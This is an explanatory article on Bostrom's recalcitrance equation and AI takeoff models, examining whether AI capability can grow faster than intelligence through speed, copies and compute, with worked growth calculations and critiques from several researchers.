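# Recalcitrance in AI takeoff, and whether capability can grow faster than intelligence

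## Bostrom's equation and the words it uses

Recalcitrance is the difficulty of making an AI system more intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning in *Superintelligence* (2014), as part of a short model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In the model, a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that people and machines put into improving it, divided by its recalcitrance. Forecasters still use Bostrom's vocabulary, though economists and AI researchers have since written more exact growth equations.

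The model bears on whether AI gets more done because it has become smarter or because there is more of it. A company can get ten times the work out of AI by building a better system, or by renting ten times as many computers and running ten times as many copies of the system it already has. In a narrow sense, intelligence is the quality of a single AI system's thought, apart from its speed and the number of copies running. Capability is what a system, or a group of copies, can get done with the hardware it has. Renting more computers raises capability but not intelligence in this narrow sense. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a wider sense that includes speed and the number of copies.

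### Good's explosion and Bostrom's takeoff

The argument that machines could drive their own takeoff goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the argument depends on a premise Good did not spell out, which is that the design step repeats, with each machine building a better successor. Ord calls this repeating process recursive self-improvement, even where it only multiplies the speed of progress or the gains soon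 fizzle out.

Good also had a plainer reason for expecting ultraintelligence. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not pay. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. He was imagining a very large artificial neural network, which he priced at ten dollars a neuron, so the extra money would presumably have gone on a bigger machine.

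Later writers differ in how strictly they use Good's phrase "intelligence explosion". It usually means accelerating growth in machine intelligence, driven by AI improving AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing for policymakers, applies it to any case where years of AI progress happen in months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses it only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. A forecaster could therefore predict an intelligence explosion by GovAI's definition but not by the stricter one.

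Bostrom's takeoff starts when a machine matches a representative human adult who has the information sources and technology of a developed country in 2014. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long this takes. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time to train experts, try out policies and negotiate treaties. A moderate one lasts months or years, and governments would have to respond with the institutions they already had. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, and the outcome could be settled before anyone noticed anything. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but conceded that no change of such size and speed had ever happened.

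*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still sorts scenarios into these classes. But Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both endpoints of a takeoff very slippery and prefers to time it by its effects in the outside world. Her main measure is how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, happen in each calendar year.

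### The equation

Bostrom writes his model as

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

or, in symbols, dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power is "quality-weighted design effort", so an hour of a brilliant engineer's work counts for more than an hour of a novice's. Recalcitrance is the inverse of the system's responsiveness to that effort. Suppose a laboratory doubles its effort just as the easy improvements run out and recalcitrance doubles. Progress continues at the old rate. If recalcitrance had halved instead, progress would have become four times as fast.

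Recalcitrance can move either way as work proceeds. Engineers usually make the easiest improvements first, and this pushes it up. Some improvements make later ones easier, and Bostrom compares the whole course to a jigsaw puzzle: the corners and edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because so few places remain. (Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, is mistaken in stating that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance.)

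Benthall's objection that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities is stronger. Bostrom himself calls the expression "merely qualitative" until somebody specifies how to measure them. The forum post *What is optimization power, formally?* makes a harsher complaint, that Bostrom's definition of optimization power is empty because it depends entirely on the other two terms. This complaint has some force, because Bostrom proposes to calculate a system's recalcitrance from the effort applied and the resulting improvement, and under that procedure no observation could contradict the equation. Its predictions have to come from separate claims about how effort and recalcitrance will change. *Davis on AI capability and motivation* is a reply by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, to a sceptical review of the book. It defends the equations as a toy model for laying out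 possibilities and cites Bostrom's warning that he meant them "for illustration only".

### Crossover

Bostrom splits optimization power by where it comes from:

O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

The system's contribution is the work it does on itself, the project's is the work of the team building it, and the world's is the outside work that feeds into the system, such as the semiconductor industry's progress on chips. Crossover is the point after which the system contributes more than the project and the world combined. Bostrom allows that crossover may be gradual, as the system overtakes its developers at one task after another.

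In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, uses Google to show what crossover would mean for an ordinary company. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, perhaps a couple of minutes a day, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is far too weak to notice. Now suppose Google also arranged its employees' meals, organized their thoughts and drove their cars, and made all these services 10% more efficient at once. Its staff might become nearly 10% more productive. Grace writes that Google would then have reached crossover, because most of what went into its work would be its own products.

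Past crossover, growth in the system increases the effort that goes into further growth. In the simpler of Bostrom's two calculations illustrating this effect, recalcitrance is a constant k and the AI does all the work, applying its whole intelligence to improving itself. Then dI/dt = I/k, so intelligence grows exponentially, as I = Ae^(t/k), with a fixed doubling time.

The other calculation assumes that recalcitrance falls as the system improves, so that R = 1/I. While outsiders do nearly all the work and supply a constant effort c, this gives dI/dt = cI, and Bostrom sets c so that intelligence doubles every 18 months. The AI's own effort equals I. At crossover it matches the outsiders' effort, which doubles the total, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Just under 18 months after crossover, the system has grown a thousandfold, and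 at 18 months the formula gives infinity. Bostrom adds that physical limits would break the pattern before then. Much of the explosive growth comes from the assumption R = 1/I, which yields exponential growth even without the AI's help.

Grace compared two hypothetical projects that each started at a tenth of the size of the world and initially grew at the same pace. One supplied all its own inputs, and the other depended mostly on the world. The self-sufficient project exploded far sooner and more abruptly, while the dependent one did not reach crossover until it had grown as large as the world. When and how abruptly a real AI project takes off would therefore depend heavily on how much outside help it uses.

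### Recalcitrance path by path

Bostrom finds recalcitrance fairly high for ways of raising intelligence without advanced machines. Better public health and diet bring steeply diminishing returns, because the large gains come from ending severe malnutrition, which all but the poorest countries have mostly done. Drugs that sharpen thinking might get easier to improve before they get harder, because neuropharmacologists have paid little attention to healthy brains and still lack basic knowledge. Recalcitrance for genetic enhancement follows a U-shaped curve. Selective breeding over many generations is very hard, cheap testing and selection of embryos would make progress much easier, and progress would become hard again once the best existing gene variants were in use. Children also take years to grow up, which counts strongly against a fast or moderate takeoff by this route. Brain implants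 look very hard to improve at first. If they ever worked well, most of the combined system's intelligence would end up in the computer, and the problem would become one of improving AI.

Bostrom also rates the recalcitrance of organizations as high. He estimates that people's vast efforts to make them run better raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. Human organizations also work at human speed, so he cannot see how even radical reform could produce more than a slow takeoff. He rates the internet's recalcitrance as moderate and expects it to rise as fewer inventions like email and the search engine remain to be made.

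Recalcitrance would follow a different course for whole brain emulation, which means running a scanned human brain as software. Making the first emulation would take an industrial effort in scanning and image interpretation, but improving it afterwards would be a software task. Programmers could add neurons to a region of the cortex and observe the effect, or look for models of the same cells that need less computation. Managers could learn to organize workers whom they can copy and reset. Bostrom therefore expects recalcitrance to fall sharply when the first human emulation runs, then rise once the obvious inefficiencies are gone and further scans add little. Laws against copying emulations could raise it sooner.

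Bostrom gives no single estimate of recalcitrance for AI algorithms, since different designs may differ greatly, but he describes how progress past human level could come suddenly. Programmers might lack one key insight while everything else is ready. Or an AI might have both specialized techniques and a weaker faculty of general reasoning, and use whichever gives the better answer. Work on the general part would then show no results until it overtook the specialized part, after which the whole system would improve quickly. Bostrom also borrows a point from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, a dull person and Einstein are almost side by side, though people think of them as the two ends. An AI that had moved slowly up the scale for decades might therefore cross the gap between them in a month.

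A good objection, from a comment under Grace's post, is that the cases of the two-part system and the misjudged scale show how observers could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but give no reason to expect it to be low. A missing insight could hold up any technology, and large breakthroughs of that kind seem to be rare.

Bostrom has more confidence in what he calls content, the knowledge in a system as opposed to its core design. He imagines an AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at machine speed. It reads the Library of Congress within weeks and ends up knowing far more than any human. Grace replied that developers would probably have used up this ready-made content before their system reached human level, and that it could give only a one-time boost. Events have supported her view, since developers trained large language models on huge amounts of internet text from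 the outset, when the models were still well below human level on most tasks.

The remaining factor is hardware. Bostrom reasons that computing power scales roughly with funding in the short term, so twice the money runs twice as many copies, and cloud services let a project expand without waiting for new machines to be delivered. A million dollars could expand a system that fits on a personal computer by a factor of thousands, but a system that needs a supercomputer would cost far more to expand. Later, prices might rise as digital minds use more of the world's computers. After that, chipmakers would build new plants and improve the technology, and customized chips might add a further one-time gain of ten to a hundred times. Bostrom concludes that hardware recalcitrance will not be very high, and he raises the possibility of a hardware overhang, a stock of existing computers that new software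 could suddenly put to use. He thinks software recalcitrance is harder to judge but possibly even lower.

### Effort, and Grace's reconstruction

Bostrom argues that a fast takeoff could happen even without low recalcitrance if effort rose quickly enough. He expects effort to rise when a machine reaches human level, because its promise will attract money, researchers and computing power. After crossover, the machine will also add its own growing effort.

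Grace checked the claim about money against one technology, renewable energy, which she picked before looking at the data. Public funding in developed countries jumped in the early 1980s, following the 1979 oil crisis. The measures of technical progress showed little effect, and some ran in almost straight lines. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) reports this as a doubt about crossover, though it bears more directly on the earlier phase, when outsiders supply the effort. In Bostrom's terms, either the extra money bought little good design work or recalcitrance rose along with it. One technology is not enough to show how AI progress would respond to more funding.

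Grace also wrote the argument out in ten steps, adding the assumptions it seemed to her to need:

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, by definition.
2. Recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
3. The effort that goes into AI research will increase after that.
4. The ratio of effort to recalcitrance will therefore stay about as high for a while before crossover.
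5. A high ratio before crossover either produces explosive growth or means that crossover is close.
6. So human-level AI will reach crossover within minutes to years.
7. After crossover, effort will climb ever faster, in line with the AI's own capacity.
8. Recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.
9. So an AI at crossover will become superintelligent within minutes to years.
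10. So human-level AI will probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

Grace did not think the argument held, and she called step 5 the most controversial. A high ratio means that the system is improving fast, but not necessarily that the improvement will feed on itself. How close crossover is depends on how the system's work compares with everyone else's. Grace said that effort on particular projects increases all the time without any of them coming to rival the world as a source of useful inputs. She also noted the lack of any figure for how much effort would grow or where crossover would occur. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, doubted that one project could get so far ahead, because he thought intelligence consists of many separate mental skills and "there's no one place to improve it".

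Bostrom gives a partial answer in an endnote. The world's contribution includes only the effort that goes into the system in question, so a project can reach crossover without matching the whole world's research. But a project that buys its chips and borrows published ideas still draws on a lot of outside work.

Figures of the kind Grace wanted have begun to appear. According to GovAI, the AI company Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This steep rise lends support to the idea that crossover may be close. But the percentage measures the amount of work, whereas Bostrom's definition weights effort by quality. The percentage also leaves out chipmakers and other outsiders, so crossover could still be some way off when it passes 50%.

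The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has questioned step 8. In remarks that Brundage quotes, he suggested that exponentially growing complexity might limit the intelligence of machines and humans alike. Computers would then match people in intelligence and beat them only in quick access to knowledge.

### Hardware inside the word "intelligence"

Neither the ten steps nor the equation distinguishes a smarter system from a larger one. Bostrom writes that a project can use hardware to raise "collective intelligence", by running more copies of a program, and "speed intelligence", by moving it to faster computers. He finds it "less straightforward" whether more computing power would also raise the quality of a system's thought, but all three count as intelligence in his model. Suppose two companies put in the same effort and each get twice as much useful thinking out of their AI this year, one by inventing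 a better design and the other by renting twice as many computers. Under the equation, both have the same growth in intelligence and the same recalcitrance.

Computing power also affects the numerator, optimization power. Bostrom lists buying computers among the ways a promising project would increase its optimization power, since researchers with more computers get results sooner. Extra copies of an AI researcher also raise the system's own contribution, and enough of them could push a project past crossover even if no copy were cleverer than the last.

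The 18-month doubling in his second calculation has the same mixed origin. Bostrom chose it to match the historical pace of Moore's law (the long fall in the price of computing) combined with advances in software. After growing a thousandfold, the system attains what he calls "speed superintelligence". His best-known picture of an intelligence explosion could therefore describe a machine whose thinking becomes a thousand times faster without improving in quality.

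Bostrom does not regard a single number for intelligence as essential, and suggests in an endnote that a mind's abilities could be represented in many dimensions. If quality, speed and the number of copies were measured separately, the rented computers would increase only the number of copies. Some newer work considers inputs instead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats rapid growth in capability as weak evidence of a self-feeding loop, because more computing power can also produce such growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that AI systems can keep going without growth in outside inputs, which include training compute. The company with the better design might meet that definition, but the company with the rented computers would not.

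## Choosing what to measure: intelligence, capability or influence

Whether AI capability can grow faster than intelligence depends first on what counts as intelligence. If it includes speed and the number of minds as well as quality of thought, as in Bostrom's model, adding hardware raises intelligence almost by definition, so capability can't grow much faster. Capability can grow enormously while intelligence stays the same if only quality counts. *Forms of Superintelligence*, the third chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, describes what it would mean to far surpass humans in speed, numbers or quality of thought.

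### Speed, numbers and quality

A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation on fast hardware. An emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

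A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with our technology and a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein appears once for every ten billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at the same time. Science there would advance very quickly, even if no individual were smarter than the smartest people on Earth.

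Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a mind that is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", with a lead over humans at least as large as the human lead over elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He admits that the idea is murky, since nobody has met such a mind. But some people with otherwise normal abilities cannot recognize a simple tune, which suggests that specific talents need specific brain circuits. Humans may all lack the circuits for other talents as useful as language.

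In *Superintelligence 5* (2014), Grace compares speed, collective and quality superintelligence to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better ones. Which improvement helps most depends on the task. Someone who works at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Adding people helps most with work that divides into parts, such as running a chain of restaurants. Bostrom suspects that some problems would defeat any number of ordinary minds, because everything in them depends on everything else and nobody can check one step at a time. For example, a lone genius could write *In Search of Lost Time*, but he doubts that an office building full of hacks could match it.

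Bostrom also thinks that each kind of superintelligence could eventually build the others. The geniuses of MegaEarth might design a mind better than their own. Capability could therefore grow faster than intelligence for a while, then help intelligence catch up if AI companies used the extra capability for research.

Adding minds does not necessarily raise even collective intelligence, because Bostrom defines it by performance rather than head count. A commenter under Grace's post used four lists of significant advances to estimate scientific output since 1800. By this estimate, advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude by 2000, while the number of scientists had probably risen by about as much. The commenter blamed poor organization. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries were gone. The physicist's example was graphene, where early experiments needed little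 more than a flake and a few wires, but later ones were extremely hard to build. The figures are weak evidence, since people who compile lists of great discoveries may pick about the same number from every period. Still, under either explanation, a thousand times as many AI researchers might produce much less than a thousand times as much progress.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter doubts that speed should count as intelligence. He imagines a simulated society whose computers become steadily faster. If the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, they notice no change except that the outside world seems to slow down. If the owners use the extra computing power to add inhabitants instead, each one remains as limited as before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter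 sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and its quality.

Hutter does not claim a sharp line between speed and intelligence. An agent that speeds up while its surroundings do not has longer to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions. Many AI algorithms also give better answers with more computation. A comparison of two systems' intelligence therefore has to fix how much time and computing power each may use.

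### Human history as a test case

Human capability has grown enormously since prehistory, while individual brains have changed little. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute this growth to knowledge, tools and technology. They remark that people who can alter the planet's climate are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors. They conclude that the property to watch in AI is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Power in this sense overlaps with both capability and influence, meaning how far AI systems shape events. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI could be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with AI's help, because they count tool use as part of human intelligence.

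Bostrom describes the same history as growth in intelligence. The world's population has risen at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and spoken language, writing and printing have let people combine their thinking. He writes that humanity today comes close to being a collective superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. The economist Glen Weyl went further in a talk described in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), arguing that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system that includes people and the natural world. By that definition, superintelligence has already arrived and there is no arrival to forecast. Bostrom avoids this result by requiring a collective superintelligence to far outperform the systems of the early twenty-first century.

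The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within years, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply borrows a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, who "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human because nobody can define size. A jumbo jet is certainly larger than a person, even though there may be no good answer to whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is. In the same way, Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew, even though it may be meaningless to ask whether he was smarter than Einstein. Anyone who ignored the difference between Mozart and the shrew would make bad predictions about both.

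Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in many fields people already perform close to the best possible level, because the remaining errors come from chance. The AI Futures Project accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason why they should be at the human level. In many fields, people have assumed that the current champion had reached the limit of human ability, until someone did better.

The tree shrew example shows a gap in the argument from history. Brains stayed nearly constant over the period, so the record can show that capability grows without better brains, but not what better brains would add. Comparing species is more informative about that. Bostrom notes that elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do. Human trainers have worked intensively with chimpanzees and dolphins, and ants live in large, orderly societies, yet none of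 these animals has come near human abilities. Even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of those abilities. He infers that human achievements owe a great deal to specific features of the human brain. In 2009, he had already called brain power arguably the main limit on the pace of civilization.

The two comparisons suggest that capability can far outgrow intelligence, but only in minds intelligent enough to accumulate knowledge and build on it. For AI, the question is whether current systems have already passed that threshold.

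In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe a possible "Cognitive Industrialization", in which the work that today's AI can do becomes a cheap commodity. They assume that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls fourfold each year, so a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. They expect some version of this even if the best models stop improving, though many tasks might still need people or better models. Within a decade, this would repeat the human pattern, in which capability spread and multiplied while the quality of each mind stayed the same.

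### Takeoff and visible change

Influence can also change at a different speed from intelligence. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that the speed of a takeoff refers to how fast the AI systems' intelligence changes, not how fast people see the world change. Systems with far more knowledge and skill than any human might act with great care, even though the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests sudden destruction. Sarma concludes that if developers had given the systems the right values, a takeoff lasting hours would disrupt society less than one lasting years. The distinction between intelligence and visible change holds even without those values, though Sarma's conclusion depends heavily on them.

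By this usage, Cotra's measure of takeoff, which counts years of progress in physical technology per calendar year, tracks a consequence of growing intelligence rather than intelligence itself. That consequence may lag well behind the growth that produced it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the history of electric power, whose benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and reorganized work around production lines. Someone who dated progress in electrical engineering by factory output would have put it decades too late. A forecaster could likewise date growth in AI's intelligence too late, or could mistake a burst of adoption for a burst of new intelligence.

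Hutter adds that an intelligence explosion might be impossible to recognize from outside. People watching a simulated society that kept speeding up would soon be unable to follow what its members were doing. Efficiently compressed information looks like random noise, so the society's activity might come to look like noise too.

### The problem of scale

Bostrom's growth equation treats intelligence as a single number. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), a forum post, objects that his book uses the word in three senses: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a general mental power that one number can measure, and skill at prediction and planning. An AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task will by definition be better than they are at designing AI, but those tasks require many separate skills, which may not reduce to a single quantity that the equation can describe.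 A score for general mental power could go into the equation, but a machine with a high score might still be poor at designing AI.

A commenter replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once, each helping the others. This is a fair answer, since feedback can involve several variables. But the forecaster then needs a set of linked equations and must find out how strongly each ability affects the rest.

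Even an agreed ranking of systems from least to most intelligent would not say how far apart they are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* illustrates this with chess. Players' Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose a chess program gains 400 points a year, and ignore draws:

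| Year | Elo rating | Odds of beating the original program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 |
| 3 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 |

The rating rises linearly while the odds grow exponentially, although both columns describe the same games. Ord notes that researchers have called progress in computer chess merely linear, unlike progress in other fields, when they could equally have called it exponential.

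The choice of scale also determines whether recalcitrance rises, falls or stays constant. Suppose the programmers put in the same effort every year, and the program gains the same number of Elo points each time. Recalcitrance is then constant on the Elo scale. The program's odds of beating its original version rise by 9, 90 and 900, so recalcitrance measured by the odds falls tenfold each year. Its share of wins against that version goes from 50% to 91%, 99% and 99.9%. Those gains shrink, so recalcitrance measured by share of wins rises steeply. A claim that AI is getting harder or easier to improve therefore means little without a stated scale.

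The same difficulty affects forecasts based on computing power. Genewein and colleagues say that exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capability. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Some of that range comes from uncertainty about diminishing returns, but the rest would remain even with perfect data because there is no agreed unit of capability.

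Some conclusions stay the same when the scale changes. If a program's playing strength went to infinity by a certain date, so would its logarithm, the Elo rating. Ord therefore finds that growth towards infinity in finite time is easier to define consistently than growth that is merely faster than exponential. The exception is when one of the two scales has a maximum. Suppose an AI system fails at 4 tasks in 100 one year, then at 3, 2, 1 and finally none. Its success rate rises by one percentage point a year, from 96% to 100%, but the average number of tasks per failure rises from 25 to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity. A graph of tasks per failure would look like an intelligence explosion, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on one set of tasks.

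Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from how people measure something. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to show that nothing there was really infinite. Hutter had given a similar example. If perfect chess counts as 1 and a program's skill I climbs steadily towards it, the rescaled measure 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity, though he thinks the original scale is more natural.

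Ord's warning applies to the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress published by the evaluation group METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, however long they were, but it could still learn slowly or lack creativity.

### Efficiency explosion or intelligence explosion

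Several recent models of AI takeoff avoid measuring intelligence by measuring efficiency instead. They start with an AI that can do research as well as a person and ask how cheaply it can run. The amount of AI labour is then

L = C × A

where C is the computing power devoted to research and A is the AI's computational efficiency. Suppose a company's computers can run 1,000 AI researchers at once. If the researchers find a way to halve the computation each of them needs, the same computers can run 2,000, and the larger group looks for the next saving. Under some conditions this loop speeds up.

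Ord calls such a loop an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion, because the number of workers grows while each stays as clever as before. Hutter raised the same doubt about software in general, noting that when two programs always give the same answers, the faster one is not obviously more intelligent.

The loop also differs from hardware-driven growth. In the example, the second thousand researchers came entirely from better software, with no new computers. Doubling C would have had the same effect on L, so a forecaster cannot tell from a count of AI workers whether software or hardware produced the increase.

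Ord still thinks that efficiency models may give something like a lower bound on progress. At every stage, AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and the best strategy would presumably combine gains in efficiency and intelligence. If an efficiency model predicts rapid progress, the real process could be faster still. This holds as long as the model is right about how labour turns into new efficiency gains. If research stalls for lack of experiments, for example, the lower bound would be too high. The bound also applies only to overall progress, so it would not guarantee any rise in the quality of thought.

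Ord doubts that unlimited effective compute would make current kinds of AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off on other problems. A system's efficiency could then rise without limit while it remained worse than people at some intellectual work.

### Measures for a forecaster

A forecaster can measure intelligence by comparing one copy of a new system with one copy of an old one, giving both the same time and computing power for each task. The most informative problems are those the old system cannot solve even with many copies or much more time, because speed or numbers alone cannot explain the new system's success on them. The comparison does not show why the new system is better. Growth in intelligence may itself depend on hardware, since a larger training run can improve the quality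 of a system's thought.

The main error is to treat a test score as a measure of general intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the exam emphasizes recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, and leaves out much of what lawyers do. They add that the easier a task is to test, the less it tends to resemble real professional work. Researchers also disagree about what a test should reward. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Ord cites, regards intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, so a system that needs a thousand times as many examples to reach the same score would be less intelligent.

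The natural measure of capability is how much work a whole operation completes to a fixed standard in a month with the hardware it has. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend testing AI products with professionals under realistic conditions, which suits this purpose better than an exam. The likely error is to attribute a gain to better thinking when it came from running more copies. If an AI company finishes twice as many software projects this year as last, that figure should be reported with the number of copies it ran and the computing power they used.

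Influence is the hardest to measure, and the two sides of the debate over "normal technology" disagree about how to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measuring how intensively people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use can understate influence. The average person, for example, spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. A single chatbot session could also affect world trade if officials used it to work out tariff rates. Several news outlets reported in 2025 that American officials might have done so, which the government denied.

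The group suggests that willingness to pay may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to its users. But spending measures what AI is worth to the buyer, and AI's effects on everyone else may be much larger or smaller. A bank might pay millions for a system that sorts its mail, while a minister gets advice on tariffs for free. A forecaster could track hours and spending, and keep a separate record of major decisions that AI made or changed. That record would be incomplete, because officials and companies do not always disclose using AI.

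## Working out whether growth speeds up or slows down

After choosing a measure, a forecaster still has to work out whether its growth will speed up or slow down. In Bostrom's equation, this depends on how effort and recalcitrance change, and the simplest versions take a few lines of algebra.

Let an AI start with intelligence I = 1 and do all the work of improving itself, so that effort equals I. Measure time in years, and let recalcitrance start at 10. It could then stay constant, rise with intelligence or fall:

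- If recalcitrance stays at 10, then dI/dt = I/10. Intelligence grows exponentially and doubles every 6.9 years.
- If it rises as 10 times I, the two I's cancel and dI/dt = 0.1. Intelligence grows by 0.1 a year for ever.
- If it falls as 10 divided by I, then dI/dt = I²/10. The solution is I = 1/(1 − t/10), which reaches infinity in year 10.

| Year | Recalcitrance 10 × I | Recalcitrance 10 | Recalcitrance 10 / I |
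|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.100 | 1.105 | 1.111 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

After one year the three systems differ by about 1%, and no measure of machine intelligence is anywhere near that precise, so a forecaster with a short run of data could not tell which path a system was on.

You also can't tell much about how fast a system grows from the shape of its curve. If the unit of time were a minute instead of a year, the system with rising recalcitrance would still grow linearly, but it would gain 0.1 a minute and grow a thousandfold in about a week, which is close to what Bostrom calls a fast takeoff.

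### Benthall's case for slow growth

Benthall builds an argument against an intelligence explosion on rising recalcitrance. In his model, both effort and recalcitrance consist of a constant plus a multiple of intelligence:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

Here aI is the system's own effort and b is everyone else's. As I grows, the constants b and d matter less, and the yearly gain approaches a/c. Suppose effort is I and recalcitrance is 9 + I. At I = 1 the system grows by 10% a year, at I = 9 by 5.6%, and at I = 91 by 1%. Growth looks almost exponential at first, but the system never gains more than one unit a year.

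If effort is proportional to intelligence, any recalcitrance that rises without limit, whether or not it rises in a straight line, will eventually make growth slower than any exponential. But effort might grow faster than intelligence, because a more intelligent AI could also earn more money and rent more computers. If effort grew as I², a recalcitrance of 10I would give exponential growth again. Bostrom had this kind of case in mind when he argued in *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, the fourth chapter of his book, that fast-growing effort could outweigh a moderate rise in recalcitrance.

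Bostrom also discussed diminishing returns, so he and Benthall disagree mainly about when recalcitrance will rise. Bostrom suggests it might stay low from around human level until well past crossover, perhaps until the system nears the physical limits of computing.

Benthall has a second argument, which would put the rise much earlier. He reasons that becoming more intelligent in any field partly means predicting better in it. If a system cannot do much to improve its own predictions, it cannot set off an explosion. He models prediction with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of data D:

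P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data came in. P(D|H) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Benthall finds four things that a predictor of this kind could improve:

- **Accuracy.** Many programs only approximate the formula, so they can get closer to it. None can do better than calculating it exactly.
- **Speed.** A system can look for faster methods until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
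- **Prior.** By definition the prior is whatever the system has not learned from data, so Benthall holds that the system has no intelligent way to improve it.
- **Data.** Better data has no obvious limit, but the system must get it from the outside world, and how hard that is depends on its surroundings.

He concludes that a self-improving system would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and that both may get harder to acquire. He concedes that the argument is not decisive.

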